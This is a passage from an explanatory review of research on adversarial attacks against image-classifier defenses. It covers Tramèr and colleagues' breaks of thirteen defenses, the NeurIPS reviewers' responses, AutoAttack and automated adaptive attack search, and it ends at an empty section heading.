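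| Building a special search | Turning a Weakness into a Strength |

Several of these placements are debatable. Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy could move to the first group, because its designers already had the right loss and apparently failed to try it on every wrong class. The new attack on the speech defense differed from the designers' own attack mainly in implementation details. Breaking Error Correcting Codes required a different loss as well as a repaired gradient. The last few points for Ensemble Diversity required a different attack in addition to tuning.

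One reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues thought that most of the defenses were broken with EOT, BPDA or better PGD settings, and asked how many needed a careful adaptive attack. "Most" is an overstatement, because one of these techniques made the main difference for only three defenses (Ensemble Diversity, ME-Net and Mixup Inference) and arguably for a fourth, k-Winners Take All, where Tramèr and colleagues describe their smoothing as similar to EOT. The question is still a good one, since by the grouping above six of the thirteen needed a new objective or a new search method, and one or two of those six are doubtful.

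The grouping also counts against a claim in Carlini's blog post. He wrote that the papers argue at length that their results aren't due to breaking the attacker's optimiser, but that "in all cases, they are". The claim fits the defenses with jumps or vanishing gradients. It doesn't fit Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, which the study describes as unlikely to mask gradients, or Ensemble Diversity, for which it reports no sign of masking. The original evaluations of these two defenses failed because of a bad loss and too few steps, respectively.

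The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to its difficulty. The attack on Ensemble Diversity took six, but most of them only changed a number and reran the same code. The attack on the detector in Turning a Weakness into a Strength took two, but the first required the insight that a good adversarial example must lie somewhere on a line between two bad ones. The seven stages for the generative classifier reflect the work better. They include several dead ends, and the simplest attack came near the end.

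### Hours and processor time

The number of hours each break took is unknown, and neither the paper nor the workshop slides give a figure. Carlini wrote that the four authors had spent "the last two months" on the thirteen defenses, an average of less than five calendar days per defense. That average doesn't show how many hours they worked or how unevenly they divided them among the defenses.

The nearest thing to a measurement concerns a different defense. In September 2020, Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, published a recording of his whole attack on a detector that plants trapdoors in a network as bait for attackers. It lasts just under two and a half hours, starting when he first opened the code:

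| Minutes in | Progress |
|---|---|
| 26 | Begins writing ordinary PGD |
| 44 | Begins confirming that it matches the published results |
| 59 | Starts on a stronger attack |
| 72 | Detector's AUC down to 0.40 |
| 116 | AUC down to 0.25 |
| 142 | AUC down to 0.017 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Setting up and reproducing the original result took about two fifths of the session. The later progress came from a loss that switches between two goals, depending on whether the image already fools the classifier or the detector, similar to the one used in the attack on the asymmetrical defense.

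Carlini's recorded attack shows that a complete break can take an afternoon. He concluded that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a published defense, but one session by one of the most experienced attackers in the field is weak evidence for that. He also had the designers' code, and he published the recording after the attack had worked. Some of the thirteen defenses, such as EMPIR and the sparse Fourier defense, took fewer attempts to break than the one in the recording.

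The amount of computation is easier to establish, and it varied widely between attacks. The attack on EMPIR took 100 steps per image. The attack on the asymmetrical defense took 900 because it tried nine wrong classes, and the attack on Error Correcting Codes took up to 4,500. The attack on k-Winners Take All evaluated the network two million times per image. The first search against Turning a Weakness into a Strength took several minutes per example, and a binary search later replaced it.

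More computation did not always make an attack stronger, though. ME-Net's designers ran PGD for five times as many steps as Tramèr and colleagues did, but those steps went in unreliable directions.

Computing time did limit the study in two cases. Tramèr and colleagues did not push the Mixup Inference attack further, and they left one version of ME-Net untested. They would have needed about ten CPU-years to build that version before attacking it, which a released copy of the model would have made unnecessary.

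Carlini suggests that the designers had not done more of this work themselves because they had little reason to try hard to break their own defenses. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it is left with a negative result that conferences don't accept. He doesn't accuse anyone of planning a bad evaluation. Strong attacks take time, and if reviewers don't ask for them, designers will probably spend that time on something else.

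## Which attack themes recurred across the thirteen, and how far do they generalise?

Tramèr and colleagues also sort the breaks by their lessons for designing attacks. They identify six themes, plus a "meta-theme" of simplicity that they apply to all thirteen defenses.

The attackers' rule is to start as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add complexity only when that fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose. When the first line search against Turning a Weakness into a Strength missed some solutions, trying a finer set of points was enough to show why. If the designers' own four-part loss fails, the cause could be any of the four losses, their weights, the approximated gradients or the optimiser.

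The study also claims that its attacks are consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. This is true of the line search, but the new attack on the generative version of the asymmetrical defense is more complicated than the designers' own, which used a loss with a single term. The claim fits how the researchers developed their attacks better than it fits all the finished attacks.

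### The six themes

A table in the study marks which themes each defense illustrates. Counting the marks gives these totals:

| Theme | Defenses | Why it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defense, or something close to it | 6 | A perturbation made for one part of a system often fails on the whole | The sparse Fourier defense fell once the attack included its recovery step |
| Target the important parts | 6 | The attack has fewer terms to optimise and wastes less effort | One of four score terms decided the generative classifier's answers |
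| Adapt the objective | 5 | Some losses make the same goal much easier to reach | Copying a clean image's logits got past The Odds are Odd |
| Keep the loss consistent | 5 | A better loss then means a stronger attack | Raising every detector's score improved the original loss against the asymmetrical defense without changing the answer |
| Vary the optimisation method | 5 | One kind of search may succeed where another gets stuck | The Brendel-Bethge attack fooled Ensemble Diversity on the images that PGD couldn't |
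| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | 3 | A model learns to resist only the kind of examples that training finds | ME-Net trained against an attack that didn't average over its masks |

Most defenses illustrate more than one theme, and no theme applies to all thirteen. The counts are a rough guide to how often each problem came up, because the marks show which themes a case illustrates and don't list everything the attack used.

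Trying a different attack helps only if it can find adversarial examples the previous one missed. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. They also warn against using BPDA on just any non-differentiable function, because it works only when the function is already almost differentiable.

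### The whole defense or its weakest part?

The first two themes seem to conflict, because one is to attack every part of a defense and the other is to concentrate on one or two parts. Attacks on the sparse Fourier defense failed when they ignored its recovery step, but attacks on the generative classifier failed when they targeted all of it.

An attacker can leave out a part of the defense if it has little effect on the answer. The recovery step changes the image the network receives, so a perturbation computed without it may not survive. Three of the generative classifier's score terms hardly differ between classes, so an attacker can leave them out and still predict which class the classifier will choose. An attacker can measure how much each part contributes before deciding what to include.

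An attacker can optimize "a function close to" the defense instead of the defense itself, as long as that function has useful gradients and usually gives the same answer, and the final test uses the real defense. A closer function doesn't always make the attack stronger. A more exact gradient for ME-Net's masking step made the attack slightly worse.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, used the same approach on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as papers that cite each other. An attacker adds or removes links. One defense, SVD-GCN, first replaces the table of links $A$ with a simplified version, $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$, which tends to filter out an attacker's changes. The gradient through this step is very unstable. For an attack that changes the links by $\delta A$, they therefore used the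 substitution

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ \mathrm{Weight}(A)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The weight estimates how well each changed link would survive the simplification. The attacker can then look for links that the defense won't filter out, without computing a gradient through the filter. In one setting, this reduced the defense's accuracy to 9%.

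Mujkanovic and colleagues also advise switching off parts that make the search harder but barely help the defense. They stress that the whole defense must be back in place for the final evaluation.

### Winning with an inconsistent loss

EMPIR is an exception to the fourth theme, because Tramèr and colleagues broke it with a loss they knew was inconsistent. They conclude that the themes aren't strict rules.

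A consistent loss matters more for a designer who reports that attacks failed than for an attacker whose attack succeeded, because an attack might fail because of a bad loss rather than a strong defense.

The standard is also stricter than it first appears. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual first choice for PGD, isn't consistent under the study's definition. Here are two invented versions of a dog picture, in a task with ten classes:

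| | Probability of dog | Highest wrong probability | Cross-entropy | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.20 | −0.22 | Dog |
| Version B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Wrong class |

Version A has the higher cross-entropy because the network gives "dog" a lower probability. The network still classifies A as "dog" because the rest of the probability is spread over nine classes. The margin, here the highest wrong probability minus the correct one, is higher for B, which the network misclassifies. If both versions are within the perturbation bound, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy could pick A and miss B.

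Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly used margin losses for this reason. When the goal was to misclassify as many items in a graph as possible, an attack using the average margin could still waste changes on links around items that were already misclassified, so they used a loss that levels off once an item is misclassified.

### Why adversarial training can make things worse

The sixth theme is that a defense combined with adversarial training can be less robust than adversarial training alone.

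Adversarial training lowers the loss only under the perturbation $\delta_A$ that its own attack finds, which may be weaker than the worst one within the bound:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

On an ordinary network, a few steps of PGD reach a loss close to the worst case. A component that disrupts the gradient can widen the gap. For example, if the worst perturbation would raise the loss to 3.0 with or without the component, PGD might reach 2.8 without it but only 0.9 with it. Adversarial training with the component would then use examples much easier than the worst case, so the network would learn less. Training can even lower the loss by making the network harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust.

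The component may therefore leave the network less robust than ordinary adversarial training would have made it. This probably happened with k-Winners Take All and ME-Net.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives separate evidence that a weak training attack is a problem. It examines defenses that alter the input at random before classifying it. Ten steps of PGD are usually enough to adversarially train an ordinary network, but against the defense it tests, even the paper's improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. Training with 50 steps of that attack made the defense virtually no more robust than it was without adversarial training. The obvious remedy, training with a thousand steps per image, would take about a hundred times as much attack computation as the usual ten. The paper doesn't show that training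 with a fully converged attack would have worked.

A defense combined with adversarial training can do worse than adversarial training alone, but it doesn't always. Tramèr and colleagues write that "many" combined defenses did worse, but their evidence is thinner than that suggests. They mark three defenses for this theme, and in one of them, the asymmetrical defense, they also suspect a different fault in training. Mixup Inference added its blending to an adversarially trained network and performed about as well as that network alone.

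### A useless defense that stops a given attack

Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem". For any attack, they argue, somebody can build a defense that stops it but isn't robust.

They give no proof, but elsewhere in the study they suggest an easy example. Take an undefended network and round its logits to, say, four decimal places. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, and raising one pixel by one level lowers the lead by 0.03. That drop still shows after rounding, but the rounded output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network now looks robust to PGD. But rounding can change the predicted class only when two logits are almost exactly tied, so nearly every adversarial example for the original network still works.

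An attacker can find these examples by raising the pixel by one level and reading the scores again. The lead falls from 2.0000 to 1.9700, which reveals the slope that was missing from the gradient. The designer could hide such small differences by adding a little random noise to the scores. The attacker would then have to average many readings or use a decision-based attack, which doesn't use the scores. A white-box attacker could leave out the rounding and the noise when computing gradients. Each addition stops another attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

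Error Correcting Codes contained something very similar by accident. Tramèr and colleagues compare its chain of functions to $\log(\exp(y))$, which returns $y$ unchanged in exact arithmetic but can ruin the gradient on a real computer.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because an attacker who tried every image within the bound would break any deterministic defense that has an adversarial example there. Nobody could run that attack on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 colour values and each can take up to 17 values at a bound of 8/255, which gives up to about $10^{3780}$ images. The claim is therefore best read as applying only to attacks that people can carry out. Read that way, it still explains why surviving a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, even if the list includes every attack in the study.

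### Advice for designers

Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask researchers not to use their thirteen attacks as templates. Designers should run earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defenses, only as a sanity check. In the main evaluation, they should look for the new defense's weakest points and attack them, using older techniques where those fit.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" recommends that the main text of a paper cover only adaptive attacks, with non-adaptive results in an appendix. Non-adaptive results are still useful because they show whether simple methods are enough to break the defense. They also help to check the adaptive attack, since similar results from the two kinds of attack, as with Mixup Inference, suggest that the adaptive attack is weak.

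A designer may also fit a defense to an attack without meaning to, by changing the defense until the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if a defense changes after an evaluation, the next adaptive attack has to account for the changes. They compared a final adaptive attack to testing a model on held-out data.

Some of the study's other advice is more specific:

- Report more than the detection rate, so that readers can spot errors.
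- Test the trained network without the added components, to find out where the robustness comes from.
- Try random noise, which can reveal unexpected failures.
- Don't add randomness without a principled reason, because it rarely helps.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that adaptive evaluations can contain bugs. A bug can make an attack look stronger than it is, for example by letting a perturbation exceed the bound. The paper recommends saving the adversarial images to disk and testing them with a separate script that uses the original defense and data. Its own amended PGD attack followed this procedure.

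### What thirteen cases can support

The thirteen defenses were hand-picked, so their failure rate can't be generalised to all defenses accepted at the three conferences. If they had been a random sample, thirteen failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of those accepted had overstated their robustness. The selection could bias this estimate in either direction, because a tutorial benefits from defenses with instructive faults, but the selection also included some that looked unusually strong.

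The themes are also limited because Tramèr and colleagues drew them from thirteen flawed evaluations, with no sound ones for comparison. The cases show that neglecting a theme can hide a weakness, but not how often it does or whether an evaluation that follows all six will be right.

Better evidence that the approach generalises comes from graph neural networks. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to represent them, usually the most cited in each. They reported every result. None of the seven was as robust as its designers had claimed, and many did worse than an undefended model in some tests. Seven popular defenses aren't a random sample either, and some tests covered kinds of attack that the original papers hadn't considered, but the general method still worked on a very different kind of data.

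However, this supports only part of the 2020 study's argument. Almost none of the graph defenses had ever been tested against an adaptive attack, so their failure resembles the breaks of 2017 and 2018 more than those of 2020, and it doesn't show how often a designer's own adaptive attack is too weak.

The thirteen defenses also provide little evidence about improved forms of adversarial training. One reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that it mainly covers defenses that work in other ways. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out defenses based on robust training. Both forms of adversarial training that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 had held up, so it would be a mistake to assume that other versions would fail as badly as most of the thirteen.

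The study is a good reason to be suspicious of defenses based on some other new idea. A later example is the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense, which drew on ideas about human vision. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports breaking it without any new techniques and again identifies the evaluation method as the problem. It also warns against treating a model's interpretability as a reliable sign of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had to some extent treated it as one with the asymmetrical defense.

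## What did reviewers and the defenses' authors say about the results?

Before submitting their paper to NeurIPS, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples so they could check the attacks. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

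Tramèr and colleagues don't say how many of the twelve groups ran the adversarial examples through their own defenses, so the replies can't be counted as twelve independent replications. But they are still good evidence that the attacks worked, because people who had published a defense had a strong reason to point out a faulty attack. The team also released the code for all their attacks.

Some designers of the defenses had also helped with the tests by supplying trained models or answering questions. The latest version of the k-Winners-Take-All paper by Xiao and colleagues dates from October 2019, four months before the study came out, so it contains no reply to it.

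Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, two designers of the Ensemble Diversity defense, also co-wrote *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020), which tested the defense again. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, the benchmark's white-box attacks support the finding that the defense was weaker than first reported.

### Was there anything new in it?

NeurIPS published three anonymous reviews of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. All three reviewers accepted its claims as correct and disagreed mainly about how much it added.

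The third reviewer was the most doubtful. The reviewer saw little significance in another round of breaks after those of 2017 and 2018 and the testing guidelines of 2019, especially because the attacks used known techniques.

Tramèr and colleagues replied that the lack of new techniques was a strength. If they had invented new ones, readers might have concluded that designers lacked the tools to test their defenses properly. This is a good answer because the study was meant to test how well designers used the tools they already had.

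Their answer about the earlier critiques is weaker. They wrote that designers in 2017 and 2018 lacked the motivation and the tools for strong adaptive tests, whereas nearly all of the thirteen papers claimed an adaptive evaluation that followed current best practice. But only eight to eleven of the thirteen had an adaptive evaluation, depending on how one counts. At least four of the defenses (the sparse Fourier defense, the speech detector, the generative classifier and Ensemble Diversity) also first appeared before the 2019 guidelines. The eight clear cases still show that a paper can include an adaptive attack and badly overstate its defense's robustness, which the earlier critiques had not shown on this scale.

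The third reviewer complained about familiar techniques but considered some things new, including the list of attack themes and "new tricks" such as multi-targeted attacks. Gowal and colleagues had already published the multi-targeted attack in 2019.

The first reviewer worried less about novelty than about whether defense designers would follow the advice. The reviewer feared that designers might neglect strong attacks, on purpose or by accident, and that new defenses would keep being broken. The reviewer wanted a set of strategies that others could apply, and asked why the study had not simply used query-based black-box attacks on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues answered that those attacks routinely fail, for example against randomized defenses. Two reviewers also asked whether AutoAttack, an automated collection of attacks, contradicted the claim that nobody can automate adaptive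 attacks.

### What exactly the attacker can do

The second reviewer, who claimed long experience in security research, liked the paper for showing how poor the security analysis in accepted defense papers was. But the reviewer thought the paper described its attackers too loosely. In cryptography and related fields, researchers specify an attacker by listing its oracles, meaning the kinds of question it can ask and the answers it gets. An oracle might return only a label, all the class scores, a gradient, or some of the training data.

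If two attacks both break a defense, the one that needs less access is the more serious threat. For example, a company that keeps its model's weights secret may not care about an attack that needs gradients, but it should care about one that needs only labels.

Tramèr and colleagues apologised for the lack of clarity and explained that all thirteen defenses assume an attacker with full access, and that they had used black-box methods only to get around masked gradients. The published version now says that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and "any necessary additional information". This wording makes clear which attacker the defenses claimed to resist, but doesn't list what each attack needs.

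They also told the reviewers that their attacks used the same perturbation bounds as the original evaluations, but the bounds differed for EMPIR and the generative classifier. These differences don't undermine the breaks.

The reply did not satisfy the second reviewer, who argued that access to labels can in some ways be more powerful than access to gradients, and cited *Beware the Black-Box* in support. This can happen when a network's gradients are misleading, as they are in the k-WTA network.

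This disagreement is partly about terminology. The reviewer was comparing an attacker who gets only gradients with one who gets only labels. The white-box attacker in the 2020 study has the whole model and can compute both, so is at least as strong as either. The reviewer's request for more detail was still reasonable, because the study doesn't show which defenses an attacker without the weights could also break.

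### Adversarial training, selection and the missing detail

The first reviewer noted that most of the thirteen defenses don't rely on adversarial training and suggested testing more defenses that do. Tramèr and colleagues replied that such defenses usually need no adaptive attack. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not how it processes an image afterwards, so the finished model is an ordinary network that can be tested with standard attacks.

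The word "usually" matters here, because training a network against a weak attack can go wrong. But the reply explains why such defenses would have been poor material for a tutorial on designing new attacks.

The meta-review, which explains the conference's decision on the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, mentions concerns about how systematically they had chosen the defenses. None of the three published reviews raises this concern. The first reviewer thought the thirteen defenses covered a wide range of techniques, and the third called them sufficiently diverse. The concern may have come up in the reviewers' discussion, which NeurIPS did not publish.

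The authors say they report every defense they initially selected, but this only partly answers the concern about how the defenses were chosen, because they still picked the thirteen by hand. The third reviewer suggested covering only a few interesting defenses in the main text, so that readers could follow a full analysis. That would have made the paper easier to learn from, but also made the selection look more suspicious.

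The first and third reviewers complained that too much important material was in the supplement. In the published version, Tramèr and colleagues still summarize each defense briefly in the main text and put the full evaluation in an appendix, citing lack of space.

The summaries leave out much of what a reader would need to learn the method. The summary for the generative classifier doesn't mention that the model misread clean digits by chance, which was how its authors first understood the odd results. It also reports 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which matches the attack on class scores that succeeded 99% of the time. The simpler attack on the VGG features, which worked on every image, appears only in the full account.

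Compression also introduced an error. The summary of Error Correcting Codes describes the final step as a majority vote, not a comparison with codewords.

### Accepted, with reservations

According to the meta-review, the initial reviews were mixed, but after a good rebuttal and several rounds of discussion, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper had value "although being not perfect". NeurIPS accepted it.

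After the rebuttal, the first reviewer said it had addressed most concerns but still wanted more detailed advice under each attack theme. The second considered the paper important but thought security researchers would not take it seriously without a more rigorous description of the attacker. The third accepted the explanations about earlier work and asked for them to be added to the paper.

### The same defenses against a weaker attacker

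*Beware the Black-Box* examines the second reviewer's question of whether a defense that fails when the attacker has its weights might still be useful when the weights are secret. It tests nine defenses, including four of the thirteen: k-Winners Take All, Error Correcting Codes, Ensemble Diversity and The Odds are Odd.

They used two kinds of attacker, and neither could see the defended model. The weaker one ran a transfer attack from a network that it trained on the original images and their correct labels.

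The stronger attacker can also send images to the defense and read off the labels. It proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the defense to label its training images and discards the original labels.
2. It trains a small network on the answers, so that the network imitates the defense.
3. It makes new images by shifting the existing ones in directions that affect the small network's answers, then asks the defense to label those too.
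4. It repeats the training with the larger set, and finally attacks the small network and submits the results to the defense.

The authors call this second attack adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues use that word for an attack designed after studying a particular defense. The second attack uses the same procedure against every defense, with different labels for each.

They measured each defense by how many percentage points of accuracy it gained over an undefended network under the same attack, and called anything below 25 points marginal. Adding those differences to the undefended network's accuracy gives the following results for CIFAR-10. The attacks are untargeted BIM with momentum, the most effective attack on the undefended network, and both attackers have all the training images:

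| Model | Clean images | Attacker without queries | Attacker with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| k-Winners Take All | 87.5% | 38.5% | 13.5% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 89.1% | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% | 61.7% | 57.8% |

The first three defenses gave no real protection against either attacker, so keeping the weights secret would not have helped. They also made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. These results agree with the 2020 study and make its findings on these defenses more worrying in practice.

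The k-WTA result also supports Tramèr and colleagues' complaint about the original transfer tests. Xiao and colleagues had reported accuracy of more than 60% against attacks generated on another network. The two experiments used different architectures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an attacker who could query the defense for labels clearly had little trouble fooling it.

It is less clear why k-WTA and Ensemble Diversity did worse than no defense at all. The authors attribute the k-WTA result to its lower accuracy on clean images, which they trace to a difference between software libraries. But k-WTA was only about 5 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network on clean images, and more than 12 points less accurate under attack. The authors have no explanation for Ensemble Diversity, which was slightly more accurate than the undefended network on clean images.

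How much training data the attacker has also matters. With only 1% of the training images, the attacker with queries left k-WTA with 77.5% accuracy, which a designer might take as a sign that the defense was working without knowing that the undefended network kept 79.3%.

The Odds are Odd is the exception, with a gain of about 32 points over the undefended network. Hosseini and colleagues had nearly evaded this detector, and Tramèr and colleagues later evaded it completely, but they could follow gradients through the network. The results are compatible, since a detector that fails against such an attack can still hinder a weaker attacker.

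However, the gain came with a 21-point drop in accuracy on clean images, probably in large part because the detector rejected many of them. In the original tests, the detector had rejected less than 5% of clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain averaged only 2.3 points across attacker strengths.

Some of the gain may also come from a limitation of the attack. The attacker discards any image the detector rejects, because the imitation network has no class for "rejected". The authors point out that this deprives the attacker of training data, but they leave open whether an attacker who learned from the rejections would do better.

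"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" also left out direct black-box attacks, which search for adversarial examples by querying the defense itself, because a little randomness can defeat them. That is a good reason to skip them for "The Odds are Odd", which is randomized, but k-WTA is deterministic, so a direct black-box attack might have worked better against it.

Buffer Zones, a defense in which several networks each transform the image differently and reject it unless they all agree, did best overall. It gained up to 67 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 on clean images. Three of the four people who ran the comparison had helped design Buffer Zones, and they took the attack setup from their own earlier paper on it. They did not claim to have broken any of the other defenses. By the standard of the 2020 study, they had not shown that Buffer Zones was robust, because they did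 not test it against an attack built specifically to defeat it.

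## Was the study right that adaptive attacks cannot be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues write in their abstract that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defense. Their conclusion goes further and says that no automated tool will ever evaluate a defense comprehensively, "no matter how sophisticated". This could mean at least three things:

- No fixed attack, run with the same settings every time, works against every defense.
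- No program can find a good enough attack by searching through combinations of known techniques.
- No machine can study a new defense, work out its weakness and write the attack, as a researcher does.

The study's evidence is mostly about fixed attacks. The study found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. It also reports that AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, did worse than the study's own attacks on two of the four defenses tested with both.

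The study's no-free-lunch argument gives no reason to expect that people will always do better than machines. It holds that somebody can always build a useless defense that stops a given attack, and this includes attacks found by a search program, because the program is itself a fixed procedure. But somebody could also build a useless defense that a given team of researchers fails to break.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

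In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many poor evaluations on the lack of a reliable test that needs no tuning for each new defense. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the perturbation bound and, with a budget of 100 steps, checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and goes back to the best image found so far. This lets it search widely at first and then refine the result with smaller steps.

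One version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{w - z_y}{a - c}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $w$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $a$ and $c$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Suppose the three largest logits are 0, −200 and −220, and the first belongs to the correct class. The loss is −200/220, or about −0.91. Dividing all the logits by 100 gives −2/2.2, the same number. A network with widely spaced logits, like the one trained with the MMC loss, therefore can't make the gradient of this loss vanish the way it does with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss and aims it at nine wrong classes in turn.

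The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and uses the network's scores, rather than gradients, to decide which to keep. It uses up to 5,000 queries.

For randomized defenses, AutoAttack applies EOT by averaging 20 gradients at every step. It leaves out FAB because FAB's examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the model can make them fail.

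Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the model's original paper had reported, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack, so they don't disagree with Tramèr and colleagues about whether a fixed set of attacks is enough.

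### The four defenses tested both ways

The four shared defenses are k-Winners Take All, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, Ensemble Diversity and ME-Net. These are the results on CIFAR-10, at a bound of about 8/255 unless noted otherwise:

| Defense | Reported | AutoAttack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 52.4% | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 31.4% | 0% | Under 0.5% |
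| The same, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.5% | Not tested |
| Ensemble Diversity, at 0.02 | 30.4% | 0% | 0%, at 0.01 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 34.0% | 1.0% | Not tested |
| ME-Net | 40.8% | 18.2% | 13% to 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they completely broke two defenses that AutoAttack broke only partly, but they don't name them. By elimination, the two must be k-Winners Take All and ME-Net. The description fits k-Winners Take All well. It doesn't fit ME-Net, because their own attack also left it with some accuracy, and the adversarially trained version's reported accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under their attack. The two teams may have attacked different versions, since the reported 52.8% is for the nuclear-norm version and the 32% is for USVT. After reading the authors' reply, one of the NeurIPS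 reviewers wrote that adaptive attacks could beat AutoAttack "in many cases", but the published figures show one clear case.

AutoAttack's separate components show why it did well on two of these defenses and less well on k-Winners Take All:

| Defense | Clean images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% |
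| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% |
| Ensemble Diversity, at 0.02 | 93.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 88.6% |

FAB did not reduce the accuracy of k-Winners Take All, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient, caused most of the drop. When Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's queries to 10,000 and ran it ten times, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. The extra computation closed more than half of the gap to the hand-made attack, but someone first had to notice that Square Attack was worth running for longer.

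Tramèr and colleagues broke Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy by aiming at the centre of every wrong class. An untargeted attack with the DLR loss also broke it, reducing accuracy to 0.49%.

AutoAttack was also run on the adversarially trained versions of two of these defenses, which the 2020 study did not attack. With adversarial training, the MMC loss kept 43.5% accuracy, about the same as the 44.0% that AutoAttack left for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The two models use different networks, but the gain that Pang and colleagues reported disappeared. Ensemble Diversity with adversarial training did far worse, keeping 1% accuracy at a perturbation bound of only 0.02. Either the attack used in training was too weak or the diversity loss undid the effect of adversarial training.

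### Searching through combinations

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate the adapting itself. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, builds a new attack for each defense out of parts that researchers had used before:

- **Attacks.** There are eight, including PGD, the components of AutoAttack and NES, a black-box method that estimates gradients from scores. The tool also chooses settings such as the number of steps, restarts and gradients to average.
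- **Losses.** The tool can aim a loss at a chosen class or at any wrong class, and apply it to logits or probabilities. One of the losses matches a clean image's logits.
- **Changes to the network.** The tool can remove a layer whose input and output have the same size, or use BPDA to replace a layer's gradient.

The changes apply only while the tool is making an adversarial example. It then tests the example on the real defense.

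Trying every combination would take far too long, so the tool narrows them down:

1. It tries the possible changes to the network with one quick attack and keeps the version that is easiest to break.
2. It tries 64 attacks on 100 images, favouring settings similar to those that have already done well.
3. It tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keeps the winner.
4. It sets aside the images that the winner fooled and searches again on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

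Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On ten models, their tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images. On the other 14, it was about as strong and typically twice as fast. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, using the tool instead of AutoAttack changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

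The gain of 50.8 points at the top of that range came from a sequence of eight attacks, whereas the usual three gave 38.1. Yao and colleagues had also built three of the ten models themselves by adding steps such as random rotation to existing models.

The second-largest gain, 47.2 points, was against k-Winners Take All with adversarial training, at a bound of 4/255. It shows how an automated search can overstate a defense's robustness. Accuracy was 64.9% under AutoAttack and 63.6% under the new tool with its normal limit of one second per image. Raising the limit to 30 seconds let the search use NES, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. The resulting attack took 38 hours to run, while the earlier one took less than two. A designer who relied on the normal settings would have had similar results from two automated tools, both more than 45 points too high.

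### How close the search came to attacks made by hand

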